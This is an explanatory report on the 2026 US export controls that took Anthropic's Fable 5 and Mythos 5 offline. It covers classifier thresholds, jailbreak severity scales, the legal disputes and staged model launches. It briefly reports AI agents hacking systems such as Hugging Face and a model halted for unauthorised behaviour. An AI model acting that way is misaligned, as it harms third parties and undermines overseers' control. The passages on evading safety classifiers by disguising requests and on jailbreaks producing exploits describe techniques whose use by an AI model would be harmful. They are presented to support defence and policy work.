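|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| 20 | 99 | 1 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 20 more attacks and blocks 250 more harmless requests, or about 12 for each attack stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops nine more attacks and blocks another 1,200 harmless requests, or about 133 for each. At the strictest setting, roughly 94% of blocked requests are harmless, because attackers are rare. Whether that setting is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

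The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a user disguises requests in a way that lowers their scores by 25 points, a dangerous request that would have scored 70 scores 45. A threshold of 20 still blocks it, but a threshold of 50 would let it through. A milder request that would have scored 40 scores 15 and gets through even with the lower threshold, but the developer had blocked such requests only as a precaution. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as one of these milder cases.

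In a later post, Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It regards finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk and mostly defensive, and would in principle like to allow it, but the classifier that helped bring Fable 5 back still blocks a large fraction of these requests. The company expects to keep blocking riskier professional work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors.

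### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended. It said they included both existing work and new proposals but did not say which were which. The last column of the table below compares them with the testing agreement Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and with President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What appears to be new |
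|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Expanded early access for officials to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers | Officials already had early access to major models under the 2024 agreement. The expansion and the dedicated staff appear to be new. |
| Sharing information | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards for officials to test, threat reports before publication, and participation in the federal vulnerability clearinghouse | Joining the clearinghouse is new, because Trump ordered its creation only on 2 June. The rest may partly formalise what the company already did. |
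| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research | The 2024 agreement already provided for joint research. The teams and the computing power appear to be new. |
| A common standard | Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Mostly new, and dependent on other companies. |

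Anthropic's promise of early testing covers any capability relevant to national security, not just the cyber skills covered by the voluntary review Trump had created. But the promise applies before "broad release", whereas the 30-day window in Trump's order comes before release to selected partners. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still give a model to a small group before officials had tested it.

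The computing power may have mattered to officials, given the reported worries in April about capacity for the government's own use. Anthropic did not say how much it would provide, and it set no deadlines or penalties for any of the commitments. Officials would therefore have to rely on the company's good faith or the threat of another order.

It is unclear whether officials demanded these promises or Anthropic volunteered them. Lutnick's reference on 26 June to the company's commitment suggests that the promises at least helped. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. Bove pointed out that it had recently filed for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again.

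### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June officials and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no common measure of severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws to help organisations decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argued in July that jailbreaks need something similar because they are a security problem that nobody will ever fully solve.

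The draft Anthropic published in July has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to write an expert-quality exploit for a single flaw in widely used hospital software. It works on the first try with one prompt, but finding it took a researcher months of specialist work. She reports it privately in January, and someone posts it online in March. A year later, free tools can write the same exploit.

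| Criterion | January | March | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 4, the maximum | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth: on how many different targets or tasks does it work? | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | High | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain it? | 0 | Maximum | Not scored |
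| Result | Provisional level based on the total | Higher total | CJS-0 |

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might well raise it in this case in January, because Anthropic gives a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason for a higher level, even if the jailbreak itself is narrow.

The model's output is the same in all three columns, and the final score drops to zero only because other tools can now do the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

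Measuring jailbreaks this way is reasonable, since blocking one model protects few people if attackers can get the same help from another. But a jailbreak's rating can then fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though that release makes the world more dangerous. The rating also depends on which other models the assessor tries, and the assessor may work for the developer.

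If Anthropic's tests were sound, other models could do every task in Amazon's report, so the finding would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic had proposed a scale that would give a very low rating to the finding that had just led the government to shut down its product, so officials could reasonably want someone else to do the scoring.

Anthropic also opened a programme through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It set up a team to monitor reports around the clock and promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* noted in August that the programme does not pay researchers. The article contrasted this open programme with the company's restricted one for chemical, biological, radiological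 and nuclear risks, and attributed the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, called Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that the company had helped write the new one. The Forum's four criteria, each scored from zero to three, are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's draft, and capability gain again matters most. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies and existing security ratings.

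A shared scale would let companies compare findings, but an industry group cannot bind the Commerce Department, which could still act on a jailbreak that the Forum's members rate as trivial. The framework is also unfinished. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime.

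## Whether export-control law covers access to an AI model

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, before any court had decided whether the department had the power to impose them. Export-control law mainly concerns goods, software and technical information that pass from Americans to foreigners. Anthropic's customers sent prompts and received answers, while the models stayed on servers. Much of the legal argument is about whether that exchange is an export.

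### How export controls work

US controls on civilian products with military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. For many products, an exporter looks up the item on a public list and checks whether it needs a licence for its destination. Other licence requirements depend on who will use the item and for what.

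The U.S. Code (2020) defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", such as the plans for a jet engine.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an export can be the release of technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as the sending of an item out of the country. Such a release is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in a California office shows controlled engine plans to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, she has exported the plans to China.

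Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the June order as covering any "foreign national". Lutnick used the legal term "foreign person", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An Indian citizen who is a US permanent resident (green card holder) is a foreign national but not a foreign person, so Anthropic could have let her use Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic would have needed a licence for her colleague on a temporary work visa, who is both. The legal term also covers foreign governments and most foreign companies.

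This distinction made the order even harder to apply, because a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a US permanent resident. If Anthropic had checked only citizenship and nationality, it would have shut out permanent residents whom the order did not cover. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

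An is-informed letter is as binding on the company that receives it as a published regulation, because the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to violate either. The letter places no new duty on competitors selling similar products, and they may never hear of it because Commerce does not publish it.

Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. But Just Security called the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, and no export control had previously covered access to these models.

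### The two provisions that Commerce cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter: an emerging-technology provision of the Act and a BIS regulation on foreign military intelligence.

| | Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act | Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations |
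|---|---|---|
| What Commerce can control | Emerging and foundational technology essential to national security | Any item subject to the regulations, including software |
| What has to happen first | Agencies identify the technology together, with a period for public comment | BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries |
| Countries named | None | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and others such as Iran and North Korea |
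| Can Commerce act by letter to one company? | Yes, as an interim control | Yes |

Section 4817 clearly supports using a letter, because Congress listed "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. The President leads that process with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would work, and how controls would affect its development in the United States. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) interpreted the law as effectively requiring this process for new controls on emerging technology.

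Neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick pointed to any such identification. Congress attached interim controls to technology already "identified", so Commerce would have difficulty arguing that interim controls are meant to let it act before the process is complete.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that the letter needed no interagency review. He may be right about the letter, but section 4817 still requires agencies to work together to identify the technology. It also describes Commerce setting licence requirements "in coordination with" the Defense and State secretaries, as appropriate.

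Citing section 4817 also subjected Commerce to a restriction it could have avoided. Commerce cannot use that section to control technology protected by the Berman Amendment, which shields "informational materials" from certain sanctions, although the Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. Nobody has settled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials. If they do, Commerce would have to rely on the military-intelligence regulation alone.

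### Whether a model counts as "technology"

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) says a model's weights are the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of certain closed models, but the law firm Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

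Plans for a jet engine are technology under export-control law because someone needs them to make the engine. It is harder to name an item that people need Fable 5 to make. The model can help with essays, spreadsheets and exploits, but people have produced all of these without it. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. The regulations include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but the firm traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

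Commerce could instead call the model software. That would be enough for the military-intelligence regulation, which covers any item, but not for section 4817, which covers only technology. The software label would also create a problem inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. So even if the model is an item, the label affects which users Commerce can reach.

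### Whether answering a query is a "release"

BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 weigh against the order. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. An agency can change its position, but Commerce did so in a private letter to one company while leaving its old advice in place for everyone else.

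BIS also took a narrow view of what counts as a release in a 2016 rule. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology does not reveal it. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a program sees the corrected program but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. The essay describes calling this a release of the model as "a considerable stretch".

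According to the essay, Commerce will probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of a model's ability, each answer arguably gives away a little of the underlying technology.

But programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. Distillation is a poor reason to treat a single query as a release, since most customers never send enough queries to train another model. Commerce could address distillation more directly by restricting bulk use.

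In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to its rules. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Even if it became law, Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to its rules.

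The table below applies the two readings to hypothetical cases, assuming that the weights are controlled technology.

| Case | BIS's earlier position on remote access | Commerce's position in the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a data centre in Japan | Export | Export |
| An engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | Deemed export | Deemed export |
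| An engineer with a green card handles the weights in San Francisco | Not an export | Not an export |
| A Canadian developer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt | Not an export | Export |
| A student on a visa in Boston sends Fable 5 a prompt | Not an export | Deemed export |

Under Commerce's reading, Anthropic's customers could also count as exporters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model. An American bank with a Fable-based assistant, for example, might need to know the immigration status of every employee who uses it. Mayer Brown thought the same reasoning could apply to other cloud products, particularly security tools that look for software flaws.

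The Harvard essay raises another possible defence for Anthropic, an exception for software that a company has disseminated widely. Commerce could reply that Anthropic disseminated access to Fable 5, not the software itself. That reply is fair, but it depends on a distinction between a model and access to it that the June letter did not make. The exception would help Anthropic little with Mythos 5, because few users have access to it.

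### Whether a rule about certain countries can justify a worldwide ban

Lutnick told Anthropic that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This claim closely matches the test in section 744.22, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

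The regulation covers only a few organisations, all of them intelligence or reconnaissance units of the armed forces or national guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department among its examples. An "unacceptable risk" that the product will reach one of these organisations is enough, and Commerce does not have to prove that any of them has used it.

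Commerce can sensibly argue that, for a hosted model, this risk exists everywhere. The regulation covers agents of the named countries wherever they are, and a GRU officer could open an account from Germany under a false name. If Anthropic cannot recognise the officer, blocking connections from Russia will not stop him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give Commerce's finding of risk "a factual basis in public record".

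But the regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", and Lutnick imposed one for any destination and every foreign person. If the chance that someone is using a false identity justifies that, BIS could use the regulation to restrict almost any online service worldwide, and its list of countries would have little effect. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

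The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to ordinary customers. An application under section 744.22 must include all known information about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews it with a presumption of denial. Anthropic would have had to apply under this rule, which is designed to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, even to serve a Canadian software company.

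On 26 June, Commerce took a more targeted approach, allowing organisations listed in an annex to give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and was satisfied with the safeguards for those organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Assessing recipients individually is closer to how is-informed letters normally work, though it is much easier for a hundred organisations than for the general public.

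### The best case for the order

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, wrote that the attempt to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk was legally dubious but that the export order was at least "facially plausible". He was writing three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter.

His best argument for Commerce is that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Suppose a user in Moscow persuades Fable 5 to explain how to build a tool for breaking into networks. If the regulations already control such tools, they could also cover the explanation, because it is information needed to develop one. Anthropic would then have sent that information abroad and the user would have read it, whether or not the user ever received the model. Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, because nobody can know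 in advance which answers will be dangerous.

This argument deals with the problem of release, but Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, which Anthropic denies. Commerce would not need a jailbreak to make this case for Mythos 5, but that model's users were selected organisations rather than anonymous members of the public.

The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and did not name the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. It also objects that answers that do not yet exist seem like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

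Commerce's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights, because they can obtain the technology itself. The agency's past guidance makes the order hard to defend for ordinary customers who send prompts, and the order's worldwide scope adds to the difficulty.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its development team included Canadians working in Canada, who could not do their jobs without the models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

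Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It made similar claims under the sanctions law that contains the Berman Amendment and under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime.

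To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Legion was plainly injured, because it lost access to a product it was using. The government could have argued that Anthropic caused the loss by switching off the models for everyone when Commerce had restricted only foreign persons. Legion had a good answer, because the order directly covered the Canadian developers. A ruling for Legion would probably have remedied the loss, since Anthropic wanted to restore the product.

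The court did not have to decide the question because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

If Legion had continued the case, the government could have argued that it was moot because nothing remained for the court to fix. Legion could reasonably have replied that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, reserved the right to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) adds that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had argued Legion's side, but it quotes the reservation directly.

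### How far courts can review an order

A future plaintiff would find it difficult to challenge Commerce's judgement about a model's danger. People can often challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act by arguing that it was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control functions from that Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Legion's claim under the Act would therefore have faced a serious obstacle.

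The exemption does not remove requirements in the export-control law itself, including the comment period for identifying emerging technology. Even when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, courts can sometimes hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside a statute, but the standard is hard to meet. Legion's best argument was probably that answering a prompt is not an export, because this argument concerns the limits of Commerce's power and a judge could rule on it without assessing the jailbreak.

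A company could also break the order and defend itself when the government seeks a penalty. According to the National Academies, under the export-control law that preceded the 2018 Act, a company could get a court to review an enforcement action far more easily than a purely administrative decision. Breaking the order would have required Anthropic to keep serving foreign users and risk criminal charges.

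Constitutional claims remain possible. In her August ruling for Anthropic, Judge Lin wrote that invoking national security without substance was "not a blank check", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic might have argued that Commerce, too, denied it a fair chance to respond. But if the case were filed in Washington, as Legion's was, any appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit. In September, that court excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance process because the matter was urgent, and Commerce would no doubt argue that a jailbreak was urgent too.

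### What a published control would look like

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control using 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. BIS would first have to identify the technical features that make a model dangerous. Every developer could then compare its models with the same standard, instead of waiting to see whether it receives a letter.

BIS would also have to decide what the control restricts. It could require a licence to send the weights of a model with certain hacking capabilities to most countries, but restrict remote access only for users in China, Russia and a few other countries. It could exempt customers whose identity the developer had checked. Listing the model would not settle whether remote access is an export, so to restrict it BIS would still need a convincing reading of its existing powers or a new law such as the Remote Access Security Act.

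The Bureau of Industry and Security could avoid the question of whether access is an "export" by regulating what Americans do for foreign intelligence services. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) already restricts some of these activities. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the restrictions to more kinds of foreign military and intelligence users and clarifying what counts as "support". Giving Russia's GRU access to a powerful model could plausibly count as support even if the model never left an American server. These restrictions would be a better legal basis for blocking particular users, but they would not justify a ban on every foreign customer.

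A published rule would take longer to prepare than a letter, and a detailed technical threshold might reveal what the government knows about cyberattacks. Commerce would probably want to keep the power to send letters in an emergency. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

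## Launches staged at the government's request, and those limited by the developers

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on Friday 26 June 2026, while Commerce's export controls still kept Fable 5 off the market. It wanted to sell the models to the public, but at the government's request it first released them to about 20 companies. Over the next five months, developers limited, delayed or cancelled several other frontier models. Where the cause is known, the developer usually made the decision itself, though officials may have had more influence than is publicly known.

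### The GPT-5.6 preview

GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper all-round model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had been previewing them to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed them at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners.

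The request came out of OpenAI's talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office. Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Stan called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. In April, officials had opposed giving new customers access to a model that Anthropic had already released.

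OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the arrangement more mildly. It says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean just sending a list. Altman's remark and Axios' report both describe approval. The records that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy support them, because the earliest email or letter in the group that names cleared partners dates from 25 June, the day before the preview began.

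Officials had a reasonable basis for concern. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. An official had already said that any model at Mythos' level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI, however, judged that Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

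The preview also covered the two weaker models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost, so the restriction denied some customers a lower price more than a new ability. But all three models showed strong gains on a second exploit benchmark when OpenAI let them reason for longer, which is some reason to include Terra and Luna in the preview.

OpenAI complied and objected in the same post. It wrote that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the June executive order. OpenAI apparently expected that refusing would delay the broad release further. The government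 had just forced a competitor's models offline, and officials had not yet designed the voluntary review that might have given OpenAI a timetable.

According to Axios, the government knew OpenAI planned a wider release very soon and supported it unless further testing raised concerns. Officials reportedly cleared the release in July, and the models became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

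OpenAI might have delayed the full release for some of those 13 days even without a government request. It gave as one reason for a phased release that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. It planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, including classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. The company had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI was surprised by the government's terms, so a voluntary preview would probably have been larger or shorter, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

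The government still had a part in choosing specialised users after general release. On 18 July, Constantin relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme for cyber defenders, now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's two sources disputed. Ordinary customers could buy GPT-5.6 by then, but a security firm that wanted a model with fewer restrictions still needed approval from both the developer and the government.

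### Launches from September onwards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and no evidence has emerged that officials delayed or limited it. Two days later, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said subscribers and API customers would follow in the following days.

That short first stage resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but its cause is uncertain. Altman had confirmed that OpenAI submitted Astra for the voluntary review, which includes a partner stage. The government's records of cleared partners run until 17 September, two weeks into the rollout, but the published index does not link them to any particular model. OpenAI also had its own reasons to start cautiously after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, and there is even less evidence about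 why.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the public release was planned for October. None of these accounts mentions a request from the government.

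Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and API customers at the same time (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reported that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and restricted some high-risk cyber requests, while planning to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

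In June OpenAI limited a model it rated below Critical to about 20 companies, but in November it sold two models it rated Critical to anyone with a suitable account. The models' abilities alone cannot explain the difference. By November officials had a finished framework and could have examined GPT-6.2 before its launch, so they may have had less need for a visible preview. OpenAI may also have built better safeguards, and the administration may have worried less about broad access once it had fixed the most urgent weaknesses in its own systems. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has said which of these reasons mattered.

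Other companies were also selling their best models widely by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The blogger Zvi noted that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, was one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2 on an index of model performance.

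### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic's longest known delay began before the government had restricted any frontier model's release. In October, Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, gives the period as February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

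The dates roughly match. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and released the first public model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. That is 105 days later, or 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. Some of that time went on testing that any developer would do, and Fable 5 was a newer model that needed safeguards Anthropic had to build before release.

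Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. The company was the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, in an essay that also called for legislation. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the two main aims were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he did not attribute it to the government.

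*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. The delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Customers keep access to current models and will notice the delay only if it makes the next model arrive later. Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages of training.

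A separate measure in the essay affects customers sooner. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports only that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. This narrower account fits better with the release of Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. Anthropic has not named the models it is holding back or given a date for them.

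Outsiders cannot easily check any of these delays. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to start. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. But the company had already told investors in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, though the only evidence for the length of the delay is the company's own account.

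### Who caused each delay

The table below includes the April and June interventions for comparison with later ones. "None known" means the public evidence shows no delay, but officials could still have reviewed the model before its launch.

| Model | Planned audience | First actual audience | Delay | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, expansion planned in April | About 70 more organisations | None of them at first | Up to about 5 weeks | Request | An official confirmed the objection |
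| First Mythos-class model for the public (Fable 5) | The public | The public, on 9 June | 63 to 105 days | Developer's decision | Amodei's account in Constantin; no rule required the delay |
| Fable 5, from 12 June | The public | Nobody during the outage | About 18½ days | Order | Commerce's letter |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | Organisations with Mythos Preview | Selected US organisations, from 26 June | At least 14 days | Order, then officials' approval of partners | Commerce's letters |
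| GPT-5.6 | The public | About 20 companies | 13 days | Request, and partly OpenAI's own caution | OpenAI and Axios |
| Fable 5.1 | The public | The public | None known | None known | No reported request or order |
| GPT-6 Astra | Subscribers and API customers | Selected organisations | Expected to be days | Not known | OpenAI submitted it for review but also had its own safety concerns |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public, in October | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | Cancelled | Developer's decision | Researchers' concerns, according to KTVU |
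| Gemini 4 Argon | Not known | A restricted group | Not known | Not known | No public explanation |
| Fable 5.2 | The public | The public | None known | None known | No reported request or order |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Subscribers and API customers | The same customers | None known | None known | Same-day release, according to Rojas |
| Unnamed Anthropic models | The public | Nobody outside Anthropic, as far as is known | Open-ended | Developer's decision | Amodei's essay, according to Scripps News |
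| Anthropic's next model | Not announced | None, because pretraining has not begun | At least 6 weeks in training | Developer's decision | Amodei's essay and the October filing |

Only two rows show the government delaying access to a model that the public was using or about to get. Customers lost Fable 5 for about 18½ days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. That is about 31½ model-days, counting the three versions of GPT-5.6 as one model. A model-day is a day on which the public lacks a model it might otherwise have had. The two periods overlapped, so the public was without at least one of these models for 27 days, from 12 June to 9 July.

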